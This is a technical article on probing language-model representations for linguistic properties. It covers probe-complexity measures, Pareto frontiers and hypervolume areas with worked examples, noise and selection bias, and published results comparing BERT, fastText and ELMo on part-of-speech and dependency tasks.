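Weight decay adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Hewitt and Liang tried constants from 0.01 to 10. For the parsing probe with one hidden layer, a constant of 0.1 raised selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. Only a narrow range of constants worked well, and Hewitt and Liang could not predict that range. They also did not scale the constants by batch size, so a value that works in their code may be too strong or too weak in other code.

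"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reduced the training set to 4,000 and then 400 sentences, because a general rule should take fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. Selectivity improved for part of speech with little loss of accuracy, but parsing accuracy fell sharply. Part of the improvement is automatic, because a smaller training set leaves more test words unseen, which lowers the highest possible accuracy on the control task.

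Training on less data raises label-shuffled accuracy, because a short list of random labels is easier to memorise than a long one, but it lowers control-task accuracy. With less data, the same probe would look more complex on a frontier and less prone to memorisation on a control task. All the probes on one frontier should therefore use the same number of training tokens.

Hewitt and Liang tested early stopping by ending training after a fixed number of steps, from 50,000 down to 1,500. Their default limit of 100,000 steps is about 40 passes over the data, so 1,500 steps is less than one pass. Stopping early had little effect on selectivity for part of speech but improved it for the multilayer perceptrons on parsing. Early stopping is an awkward way to vary capacity on a frontier, because it makes a small probe hard to distinguish from one that hasn't finished training.

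### Sampling probes at random

Hewitt and Liang's method shows the effect of each setting on its own. To draw a frontier, a researcher needs a wide spread of probes more than an explanation of each one, and Pimentel and colleagues drew their settings at random. For every combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 multilayer perceptrons with the following settings:

- The number of hidden layers is between 0 and 5, each equally likely. A probe with no hidden layers is linear.
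- The dropout rate is between 0 and 0.5, drawn uniformly.
- The hidden size is between 32 and 1,024, drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale.

When widths are sampled uniformly on a logarithmic scale, a width between 32 and 64 is as likely as one between 512 and 1,024, and half of the draws fall below 181 units. If every width were equally likely, only about 15% would fall below 181, and most of the sample would be large probes that memorise almost equally well.

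"Pareto Probing" trained each probe on the true labels and again on shuffled labels. For the two labelling tasks, it used linear probes as well as multilayer perceptrons. Each combination of task, language and representation had 50 multilayer perceptrons, 50 linear probes with a limit on rank and 50 with a penalty on the nuclear norm. With six representations in English and four in each of the other four languages, the two tasks gave 44 combinations. That makes 2,200 multilayer perceptrons and 4,400 linear probes, not counting the runs on shuffled labels. Training this many is manageable because the language model processes each sentence only once and the probes are small.

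The design covers large probes better than small ones. About eight of the 50 multilayer perceptrons in each combination have no hidden layers, so hidden size has no effect on them, and none of them has a rank limit. The narrowest hidden layer has 32 units, but Hewitt and Liang got their large improvement in part-of-speech selectivity with 10 units. The label-shuffled plots therefore lack probes in the region where memorisation starts to fall without much loss of accuracy.

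Pimentel and colleagues had already trained rank-limited linear probes that could fill this gap, but they plotted these probes only against rank, even though they list comparison between different classes of probe as an advantage of label-shuffled accuracy. One more training run per probe, on shuffled labels, would have put the rank-limited probes on the same plot as the multilayer perceptrons. A researcher repeating the experiment could add these runs and also lower the minimum hidden size to 2 or 4.

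For dependency parsing, the probe contains two multilayer perceptrons with the same architecture. One processes each word as a possible head, and the other processes it as a dependent. A matrix then combines their outputs into a score for each pair of words. A parsing probe is therefore larger than a labelling probe with the same depth and width, so the two should not be treated as equally complex just because their settings match.

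### Rank and nuclear norm

Both measures for linear probes come from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts:

$$W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the representation, and each $u_i$ is a pattern of scores across the tags. The probe measures how far the vector points along $v_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, which is never negative, and adds that much of the pattern $u_i$ to the tag scores. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum:

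$$\|W\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$$

A matrix whose nonzero singular values are 3 and 4 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 7, while a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 7 has the same nuclear norm but rank 1.

With 17 tags, the rank of $W$ cannot exceed 17, and 16 is enough for any linear probe. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the average row of $W$ from every row leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rows then sum to zero, which limits the rank to 16. For part-of-speech labelling, the rank axis therefore only needs to cover whole numbers up to 16.

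The nuclear norm varies continuously. Pimentel and colleagues add it to the usual training loss:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}) + \lambda \|W\|_*$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller norm but a worse fit to the training data. They drew $\lambda$ on a logarithmic scale between about 0.001 and 8 and also trained probes with no penalty. The penalised loss is still convex, whereas splitting $W$ into two matrices to limit its rank makes the training problem non-convex. The penalty also tends to push small singular values to zero, so a heavily penalised probe usually has a low rank.

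Pimentel and colleagues expected any such restriction to reduce test accuracy, because their linear probes have few features and large training sets, which makes them more likely to underfit than to overfit. This is reasonable for the English treebank but less certain for Marathi, whose treebank has only a few thousand words, while an unrestricted linear probe has 13,056 weights.

#### The norm depends on the scale of the vectors

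Doubling the vectors halves the norm that a probe needs for the same predictions, since $\tfrac{1}{2}W(2h) = Wh$. Two representations with the same information can therefore appear to need probes of different complexity. BERT, fastText and random vectors come from different procedures, so their scales need not match. Rescaling them to the same average length before training would remove this difference.

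Stretching only some directions of the representation can also change the probe's norm, and matching the vectors' average lengths does not correct for that. Rank is more robust because it stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the vectors, provided that the probe's weights change to match.

The norm has another problem when it is plotted against accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which tag gets the highest score, and dividing $W$ by 100 does not change the highest-scoring tag. A linear probe can therefore reach any accuracy it is capable of with an arbitrarily small norm. Accuracy still falls under a severe penalty because training drops whole directions, and a probe with few directions left cannot separate 17 tags well. A frontier drawn against the nuclear norm shows what penalised training finds at each value of $\lambda$, not the best accuracy that probes with that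 norm can achieve. This fits Pimentel and colleagues' classification, in which the norm penalty imposes a bias and leaves the probe's capacity unchanged.

#### Trained one-hot vectors are partly outside the penalty

*Pareto Probing* trains its one-hot vectors along with $W$, so they are in effect part of the probe, but the penalty excludes them. With 20,000 words and 768 entries per word, the vectors would contain 15.4 million adjustable numbers, compared with 13,056 in $W$.

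Limiting a probe's rank does not stop it from memorising each word's tag if training can also change the word vectors. A probe of rank 2 can represent the 17 tags as evenly spaced directions in a plane. Training can then point each word's vector in the direction of its most common tag, which gives that tag the highest score, so the probe can store a complete look-up table of words and tags. If the word vectors are random and frozen, the probe has to find two directions that sort thousands of words correctly, and in general no such pair exists.

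One-hot and random representations both start as random vectors that carry only the word's identity. They differ mainly in whether the vectors change during training, so comparing them isolates the effect of that change. The table gives the area under the frontier that Pimentel and colleagues report for English part-of-speech labelling. A larger area means higher accuracy for a given complexity.

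| Complexity measure | One-hot (trained) | Random (frozen) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Label-shuffled accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The advantage of one-hot vectors disappears when the horizontal axis measures memorisation. In the other four languages, random vectors do better on that axis, by 0.03 to 0.07. The shuffled-label run also trains the one-hot vectors, so anything they help the probe memorise counts towards its complexity. Much of the one-hot encoding's success with simple linear probes therefore comes from trainable parameters that rank and norm don't count. A fairer comparison would freeze the vectors or count them as part of the probe.

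#### The nuclear norm and the Gaussian prior

Pimentel and colleagues also interpret the norm penalty statistically, as a prior belief that large matrices $W$ are less likely than small ones. They define a prior proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|_*^2)$ and equate it with a matrix normal distribution, which here means an independent Gaussian distribution for each weight.

This is a mistake. The Gaussian prior uses the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared weights and also the sum of the squared singular values. The squared nuclear norm adds the singular values before squaring. For singular values of 3 and 4,

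$$\|W\|_*^2 = (3 + 4)^2 = 49, \qquad \|W\|_F^2 = 3^2 + 4^2 = 25$$

The two agree only if $W$ has at most one nonzero singular value. The error appears in both the original and revised versions of Pimentel and colleagues' paper. It does not affect their experiments, which penalised the nuclear norm directly, without squaring it. But a researcher who wants a penalty corresponding to a Gaussian prior should use weight decay, which shrinks all the singular values without favouring a low rank.

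### A series of decoders that starts from the linear solution

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) vary capacity more systematically in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, which studies image networks and has no linguistic task. They take small patches of a layer's input, compute the layer's output for each patch, and train a decoder to reconstruct the patch from that output. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the patches that the decoder recovers on held-out images.

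The simplest decoder is linear. Because the target is a list of numbers and the loss is squared error, a formula gives the best linear decoder exactly, without step-by-step training. Spiridonov and colleagues then build three larger decoders by adding a hidden layer alongside the linear map:

$$\hat{X} = (Lz + a) + (P\,\sigma(Qz + b) + c)$$

The first bracket is the linear map and the second is the added layer. $z$ is the probed layer's output, $\hat{X}$ is the reconstructed patch, and $\sigma$ is a smooth variant of ReLU. The added layer has 1, 4 or 16 times as many units as $z$ has entries. The linear map starts at the exact solution, and $P$ and $c$ start at zero, so each larger decoder begins with the same predictions as the linear one. Training then adjusts all the weights. This starting point makes a larger decoder less likely to do worse than the linear one just because its training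 went badly, which can happen in a random sample of probes.

They tested the series on four layers from each of five networks. Each layer appeared in three versions: with its trained weights, with random weights, and with weights trained for reconstruction. This made 60 cases. Before running the test, they set two conditions for the decoders:

- In at least 80% of cases, going from 4 to 16 times the width should change $R^2$ by less than 0.01.
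- In at least 90% of cases, a decoder trained on shuffled patches should have a held-out $R^2$ below 0.1.

Only 63% of cases met the condition on width, and 58% met the one on shuffled patches. For layers that compress their input heavily, wider decoders often kept recovering more, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds. Comparisons between trained and random weights were more stable. In 18 of 20 layers, the linear decoder and the widest decoder gave the same result for which weights preserved more of the input, and the difference between trained and random weights typically changed by about 0.01 from one decoder to the other.

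The shuffled-patch results are harder to interpret. A decoder trained on shuffled targets should do no better on new images than guessing the average, which normally gives an $R^2$ of about zero, yet the mean $R^2$ was 0.107 at 4 times the width and 0.124 at 16 times. One possible explanation is that the $R^2$ formula pools the variance across all positions in a patch. Guessing the average for each position would then score above zero, and the scoring method would account for part of these scores.

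Researchers could build a similar series of probes for part-of-speech labelling. The best linear classifier has no exact formula, but training can approach it because the problem is convex. They could therefore train a linear probe, add a hidden layer whose outgoing weights start at zero, and continue training at several widths. To place these probes on a frontier, they would have to score the shuffled-label runs on the training set instead of on held-out data.

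## Drawing the frontier and computing the area under it

Once the settings for the probes are fixed, a researcher can draw a representation's frontier and measure the area under it in six steps:

1. Train each probe on the true labels and again on shuffled labels to get its accuracy and its complexity. For rank or nuclear norm, the first run is enough.
2. Plot one point per probe, with complexity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.
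3. Remove every probe that another probe dominates, in the sense defined below.
4. Join the remaining points as a step function. From each point, draw a horizontal line to the right until it is below the next point, then go straight up.
5. Choose a range of complexity and use it for every representation in the comparison.
6. Add up the area under the steps within that range.

### Which probes belong on the frontier

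Write $c$ for a probe's complexity and $a$ for its accuracy. Probe $p$ dominates probe $q$ if

$$c_p \le c_q \quad\text{and}\quad a_p \ge a_q,$$

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. In other words, $p$ is at least as simple and at least as accurate, and better in one of the two. The Pareto frontier is the set of probes that no other probe dominates.

*The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) distinguishes the usual definition of dominance from strong dominance, which requires one point to be better on both measures. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) relies on strong dominance, calling a probe Pareto optimal if no competing probe has both higher accuracy and lower complexity. This requirement is weaker than the usual one because a probe can meet it even if a competitor matches it on one measure and beats it on the other. Suppose two probes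 have rank 5 and accuracies of 80% and 75%. Under the usual definition, the first dominates the second. Under the definition in *Pareto Probing*, the second is still optimal unless a probe of lower rank exceeds 75%.

Ties are common on the rank axis, where 50 probes share at most 17 values. They don't affect the area, because the extra points lie on the edge of the steps, but they can change how many probes a researcher counts as optimal. The introduction to *Pareto Probing* describes optimal probes differently, as "both simpler and more accurate than all others", which at most one probe could be.

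### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has trained five probes on representation A and two on representation B, with these results:

| Representation | Complexity | Accuracy | On its frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.70 | yes |
| A | 0.35 | 0.80 | yes |
| A | 0.40 | 0.78 | no |
| A | 0.60 | 0.86 | yes |
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | no |
| B | 0.30 | 0.82 | yes |
| B | 0.50 | 0.84 | yes |

The probe at 0.40 drops out because the one at 0.35 is simpler and more accurate, and the probe at 0.90 loses to the one at 0.60 in the same way. The height of the step function at complexity $x$ is the best accuracy of any probe no more complex than $x$:

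$$F(x) = \max\{a_i : c_i \le x\}$$

To the left of the simplest probe, $F(x)$ is zero. Over the range from 0 to 1, each horizontal piece contributes its width times its height:

$$\text{A: } 0.15 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.86 = 0.649$$

$$\text{B: } 0.20 \times 0.82 + 0.50 \times 0.84 = 0.584$$

A is clearly ahead. But if the researcher measures only the range from 0.3 to 0.6, B comes out ahead:

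$$\text{A: } 0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.235$$

$$\text{B: } 0.20 \times 0.82 + 0.10 \times 0.84 = 0.248$$

A's lead over the full range comes from the stretch between 0.20 and 0.30, where A has a probe and B does not. That stretch adds 0.070 to A's area, more than A's total lead of 0.065. B may lack a probe there because even the smallest probes memorise a lot from its vectors, or only because the random draw of settings did not produce one.

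The comparison is a little fairer if we add a probe that ignores its input and guesses the most common label. If that label covers 17% of the tokens, this probe has a complexity of 0.17 and an accuracy of 0.17 for every representation. Adding it reduces A's lead to 0.048. Because the frontier starts at a complexity of 0.17, the area between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.83, so a score of 0.79 would be close to the maximum.

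Changing the range can reverse a ranking only if the two frontiers cross. If one frontier is never below the other and is above it somewhere within the range, it has the larger area. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that only measures based on hypervolume are known to have this property. A frontier with the larger area can still be lower in places, as A's is between 0.30 and 0.60.

Pimentel and colleagues also compare representations without needing a range, by drawing a single frontier from the probes of all the representations combined. They call a representation Pareto dominant if at least one of its probes is on this frontier. In the example, the joint frontier runs from A's probe at 0.20, through both of B's probes, to A's probe at 0.60, so both representations are Pareto dominant.

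### Hypervolume and the reference point

The area under the frontier is the two-dimensional case of hypervolume, a measure researchers first used to compare optimisation algorithms. With three criteria, the region under the frontier becomes a volume. The region's outer corner, called the reference point, combines the worst values of the criteria that still count. In the calculation from 0 to 1, the reference point was a complexity of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

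Starting the accuracy axis at zero is a choice too, and it affects the result as much as the range of complexity does. The table gives the areas in the worked example under four choices.

| Range of complexity | Accuracy counted from | Area of A | Area of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.649 | 0.584 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.248 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.089 | 0.094 |
| 0 to 0.64 | 0.684 | 0.038 | 0.049 |

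In the third row, A's simplest probe adds no area because its accuracy equals the baseline of 0.70, and B has the larger area over the full range of complexity. A researcher might reasonably use such a baseline to count only the accuracy above that of a table that looks up each word's most common label.

The last row uses a rule from *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), which places the reference point beyond the frontier's worst value on each axis by a tenth of the distance between the best and worst values. The joint frontier of A and B covers complexities from 0.20 to 0.60 and accuracies from 0.70 to 0.86, so the reference point is at complexity 0.64 and accuracy 0.684. A probe with higher complexity or lower accuracy than the reference point adds nothing to the area.

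The same problem arises in search-based software engineering. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives an example in which both criteria are minimized. With the reference point at (6, 6), one set of solutions scores 11 and the other 19. Moving the reference point to (11, 11) changes the scores to 96 and 94, which reverses the ranking.

A standard rule for the reference point makes results reproducible, but it can still produce misleading scores. In *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) compare several versions of a network by error, number of connections and depth, setting the reference point at 1.1 times the worst value of each criterion. On the task of predicting the Ikeda map, a chaotic system, one version had the lowest median error but a hypervolume of only 0.142, on a scale where the best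 version scores 1. All its networks had a depth of 4, the worst in the comparison, so the depth cutoff was 4.4. This version's region therefore extended only 0.4 along the depth axis, compared with 2.4 for the top-scoring version, which had a depth of 2. The score is correct under the rule, but a reader who saw only the score would probably think this version was inaccurate.

The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues capped it at 400 for part-of-speech and arc labelling and at 700 for dependency parsing. For the labelling tasks, they also divided each area by the cap. Guerreiro and colleagues note that rescaling a criterion leaves the ranking unchanged, but the choice of cap matters. If a frontier levels off at a norm of 50, a cap of 400 puts seven eighths of the range on the flat part, so the area mostly measures the accuracy of large probes. With a cap of 100, the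 simplest probes, those with norms below 50, would occupy half of the range. A logarithmic axis would also give these probes more weight, and unlike rescaling, it can change the ranking.

For these reasons, a researcher should always publish the curve along with the area. Pimentel and colleagues agree, explaining in a footnote that reporting only the area would again reduce the analysis to a single number.

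### What to look for in the curve

The left edge is the position of the simplest probe. It shows how well a probe does when it can barely memorise, but it also depends on which probes the researcher trained. A's left edge is at a complexity of 0.20 and an accuracy of 70%, and B's is at 0.30 and 82%. We cannot conclude that A is easier to read, because no one has tried a probe of complexity 0.20 on B.

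At the other end, most frontiers reach a plateau, where more complex probes are no more accurate. Its height, 86% for A and 84% for B, is the best accuracy any probe reached with the available training data. Reporting only the most accurate probe's result gives this height but omits the rest of the curve.

The point where the curve flattens comes closest to measuring ease of extraction, or how little complexity a probe needs to recover the property. Two representations can reach the same plateau at very different complexities. The last small step of a frontier is often noise, so it is better to fix a tolerance in advance, such as one percentage point below the plateau. B gets within one point of its plateau at a complexity of 0.50, but within two points at 0.30. A reaches its plateau at 0.60 under either tolerance. Frontiers with a sharp bend, or knee, tend to score well on area, as *How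 to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* notes, because a knee combines low complexity with accuracy near the plateau.

When two frontiers cross, neither representation is better at every complexity. Here, B overtakes A at 0.30 and A overtakes B at 0.60. A researcher should report these positions and which representation leads on each side, because the area averages over this difference. Whether a crossing is real depends on how precisely the accuracies are known. The two plateaus are only two points apart, a gap that can easily arise by chance on a small test set.

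### Noise pushes the frontier upwards

Each accuracy on the plot is an estimate from a finite test set. If a probe's true accuracy is $a$ and the test set has $n$ independent tokens, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Pimentel and colleagues report 412 tokens in the Marathi test set for part-of-speech labelling and 24,958 in the English one. At 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 2 percentage points for Marathi and a quarter of a point for English. Tokens from the same sentence are not fully independent, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat larger.

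These errors bias the frontier upward, because a frontier keeps only the highest accuracies. Suppose 50 probes are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest-scoring one will score about 2.25 standard errors above its true accuracy, which is 4.4 points of accuracy on the Marathi test set.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the probes label the same test tokens. If the test set happens to contain many difficult words, every probe scores lower, and this shared error doesn't affect which probe scores highest. A correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of any two probes multiplies the bias by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the 4.4 points to about 2, which is still as large as the gap between the plateaus of A and B.

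The bias also changes the shape of the curve. The height at complexity $x$ is the maximum over all the probes up to $x$, so the bias grows as more probes are included. The simplest probe's accuracy is not biased upwards, because the maximum there covers only one probe. With 50 equally good probes, the frontier's expected excess over their true accuracy is 1.5 standard errors at the tenth probe and 2.25 at the last. On a small test set, the frontier can therefore rise by several percentage points even if greater complexity does not help. A gentle slope on 412 tokens may come from this bias, so it is weak evidence that complex probes extract more.

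Complexity is also an estimate. A probe that memorised unusually little in its one shuffled run is plotted too far to the left, which makes it more likely to stay on the frontier. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) shows that researchers can use a frontier estimated from samples to find approximations to all the truly optimal models, but that some models on the estimated frontier may be close to optimal in only some of the criteria. For instance, a probe could be close to optimal in accuracy but look simple only because of the particular shuffle.

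### Choosing on one data set and scoring on another

The standard remedy is to use separate data for choosing probes and for scoring them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes per estimate, picked the one with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss. *Pareto Probing*, also by Pimentel and colleagues, mentions no such split for its frontiers and gives no error bars.

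This remedy is more complicated for a frontier than for a single probe. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a model on the validation frontier may be dominated on the test data. Deleting it and redrawing the frontier through the rest would overstate the result, because a user relying on the validation data could have picked the deleted model. It would also give researchers a reason to submit as many models as possible and use the test set to choose among them.

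Feurer and colleagues instead compute the areas under two fronts, both drawn from the models on the validation frontier. The optimistic front consists of the models that no other model dominates on the test data, and the pessimistic front is drawn through the worst of them. The difference between the areas indicates how far the validation frontier can be trusted. They tried this on a data set of 1,000 credit applications, using random search to tune a linear classifier and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two criteria were precision and recall, which measure different kinds of error. The table gives the areas for different numbers of configurations.

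| Model | Area | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Validation | 0.566 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| | Test, optimistic | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| | Test, pessimistic | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.572 |
| Linear classifier | Validation | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| | Test, optimistic | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| | Test, pessimistic | 0.597 | 0.563 | 0.586 | 0.564 |

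The validation area cannot shrink as the search tries more configurations, because a new point either extends the frontier or leaves it unchanged. For the linear classifier, it rose from 0.580 to 0.634. Both test areas were lower after 500 configurations than after 50, so all of the apparent improvement came from selection.

Feurer and colleagues count one model as better only if its pessimistic area exceeds the other's optimistic area. By this rule, the linear classifier is better after 50 configurations and the random forest is better after 200, while the result after 500 is undecided. They also call the result after 100 undecided, but the forest is ahead in their figures, 0.597 to 0.580. The experiment used one small data set and one search per model, so the exact numbers matter less than the change in which model is better.

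There is also a simpler way to score the frontier for probes. At each complexity, the researcher takes the probe with the best validation accuracy among those no more complex than that, and plots its test accuracy. The resulting curve can fall, and a drop is a sign that a probe was chosen because it did well on the validation data by luck. When a treebank is as small as the Marathi one, the validation set is likely to be small too, and the choice of probes will be unreliable even though the scores are no longer biased upwards.

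Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds can end with different weights, so a single run might reach the frontier only because its training went well. Repeating each probe with several seeds reduces this source of error. Bagrow and Bongard trained every configuration with ten seeds and built their frontiers from the medians. A probing study could do the same on both axes, with a new shuffle of the labels for each seed. Adding seeds does not reduce the error from a small test set, because every run uses the same test tokens.

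To estimate that error, a researcher can repeatedly resample the test sentences with replacement, drawing as many as the test set contains, and recompute the test accuracies and areas each time. Resampling whole sentences is better than resampling single tokens because it preserves the dependence between words in the same sentence. Both representations should get the same sentences in each round, so that the variation they share cancels out in the difference between their areas. If the middle 95% of these differences includes zero, the test set is too small to rank the two. The researcher should keep the probes chosen on the validation data, since choosing new ones in each round would bring the selection bias back.

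Researchers should also report how many probes they trained, and train the same number for each representation. Training 50 probes on one representation and 200 on another would favour the second even if both were equally good, because the maximum of 200 independent noisy scores is about half a standard error higher than the maximum of 50.

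## Flat frontiers in part-of-speech and dependency-label tasks

Pimentel and colleagues drew frontiers for part-of-speech and dependency-arc labelling in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They probed multilingual BERT in all five languages, and in English they also probed ALBERT and RoBERTa, two later variants of BERT. These models split some words into pieces, so the researchers averaged the vectors of a word's pieces to get one vector per word.

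The frontiers were nearly flat when plotted with label-shuffled accuracy on the horizontal axis. Probes that could memorise little were about as accurate as those that could memorise a lot, and linear probes were nearly as accurate as multilayer perceptrons.

When the frontier is flat, a simple probe extracts the property about as accurately as a complex one, so the complex probe's accuracy does not depend on its extra capacity. This holds only for the range of probes that the researcher trained, and here no hidden layer had fewer than 32 units. A flat frontier also does not show that the language model inferred the property from the sentence, because a probe can often predict a word's part of speech from the word alone, and word identity may be just as easy to extract.

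### What a look-up table already achieves

To test how well word identity alone predicts the labels, Pimentel and colleagues built a look-up method that uses no vectors. For part of speech, it gives each word its most common tag in the training text, and unseen words the most common tag overall. For arc labels, it looks up the pair of words. If the pair is new, it uses the most common relation for the dependent word, then for the head, and finally overall. The table shows the method's test accuracy in per cent.

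| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 86 | 86 | 87 | 72 | 83 |
| Arc labels | 67 | 68 | 63 | 62 | 58 |

In English, a perfect part-of-speech probe could beat the look-up table by only 14 points. The table mislabels ambiguous words such as *love* when they do not have their usual tag, and it also mislabels most words missing from the training text. Marathi's low score probably comes from these missing words, because its treebank has only a few thousand words.

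A probe needs the sentence to label ambiguous words, but it can often label an unseen word from its spelling. FastText builds vectors partly from spelling, so a fastText probe can beat the table without any information about the sentence. A BERT probe that beats the table may also be relying on spelling. Researchers could better test whether a probe uses context by scoring only the test words that have more than one tag in the training text.

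Researchers still use similar checks for word identity. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trains part-of-speech probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a language model's vectors so that few entries are active at once. Its comparisons include a control task and the model's layer-0 vectors, which come before any processing of context. According to the paper, a probe relying only on word identity would fit the control task's random tags as well as the real ones. In fact, such a probe should fit the random tags better, because a control task has no ambiguous words, so even equal scores on the two tasks would suggest that the probe uses something besides word identity.

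### The ranking depends on the complexity measure

Pimentel and colleagues also report the area under each frontier. The table compares BERT with fastText, with BERT's area first in each cell.

| Task | Complexity measure | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Nuclear norm | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
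| | Rank | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| | Label-shuffled accuracy | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Arc labels | Nuclear norm | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| | Rank | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.65 |
| | Label-shuffled accuracy | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.60 |

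On the part-of-speech task, fastText has a larger area than BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish under the nuclear norm, but only in Turkish under rank. Under label-shuffled accuracy, fastText leads in Marathi and Turkish and ties with BERT in Finnish. Only English and Turkish have the same leader under all three measures. Many of the differences are 0.01 or 0.02, and the areas have no error bars.

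FastText's three wins under the nuclear norm are weak evidence, because the norm depends on the scale of the vectors. This dependence may explain why, on English arc labels, RoBERTa trails BERT by 0.08 under the nuclear norm but is level with it under rank and label-shuffled accuracy.

FastText's lead in Marathi appears only under label-shuffled accuracy, where even random vectors (0.52) beat BERT (0.50). The same probe counts as simpler on non-contextual vectors than on BERT's, which may explain the reversal. The Marathi test set also has only 412 tokens, so chance could account for part of the difference.

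#### A claim about dominance

In their text, Pimentel and colleagues say that fastText and one-hot vectors Pareto-dominate BERT on part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with higher accuracy at any nuclear norm. Their areas show that this cannot be true of one-hot vectors alone. If the one-hot frontier were above BERT's everywhere, its area would be larger, but it is smaller in all three languages:

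| Vectors | Basque | Finnish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The claim can hold only if one-hot vectors and fastText are taken together, with one-hot vectors ahead of BERT at the smallest norms and fastText ahead of it at larger ones. In English, the best probes use one-hot vectors at small norms and ALBERT at larger ones. ALBERT also has the largest area in English on both tasks under every measure.

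#### Why English arc labels stand out

On arc labels, BERT's area is always at least as large as fastText's. Its lead is 0.11 to 0.15 in English but at most 0.07 in the other languages. This may be because English shows who did what to whom mainly through word order, which a vector for a single word form cannot capture. The other four languages mark many of these relations with case endings, which fastText can pick up from spelling. The Finnish results fit this explanation. The look-up table is less accurate in Finnish than in English, yet fastText's area for arc labels is larger in Finnish under all three measures.

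Multilingual BERT may also be better at English, because it probably learned from more text in English than in the other four languages. The experiments cannot separate these two explanations.

### Are the tasks too easy?

Pimentel and colleagues attribute BERT's poor results to the tasks. BERT and its successors are known for large gains on difficult problems, such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another, but they barely improve on fastText in part-of-speech labelling. Pimentel and colleagues call the two labelling tasks "toyish", argue that they don't reveal how much syntax contextual vectors encode, and recommend full dependency parsing instead.

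The look-up table gives an independent reason for this criticism because it shows, before anyone has probed BERT, how little context can improve accuracy on a task. If the criticism relied only on the expectation that BERT should perform best, it would be circular, since researchers could then reject any task on which BERT did not.

The criticism is much stronger for part of speech than for arc labels. In Turkish, the look-up table gets 42% of arc labels wrong, so a better representation has plenty of room to improve on it. An easy task can still help find where in a network the simplest probe can extract a property, but the differences between layers will be small, and word identity may account for them.

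### Two layers of ELMo

Hewitt and Liang had this problem when they compared ELMo's two layers. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second. The table also includes their results for a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer.

| Vectors | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Perceptron: accuracy | Perceptron: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
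| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity. The control task confirms that word identity is easier to read there, but not that the probe used it on the real task. The second layer could instead hold both word identity and part of speech in a form that is harder to read.

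A researcher who used only the stronger probe, the perceptron, would learn little about what ELMo gained from training, because the perceptron's accuracy is almost the same on all three sets of vectors. It reduces the gap between the layers to 0.3 points, and it scores 97.1% on the untrained network, slightly higher than on ELMo's second layer. A rival view is that the linear probe is too weak to settle the question. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain.

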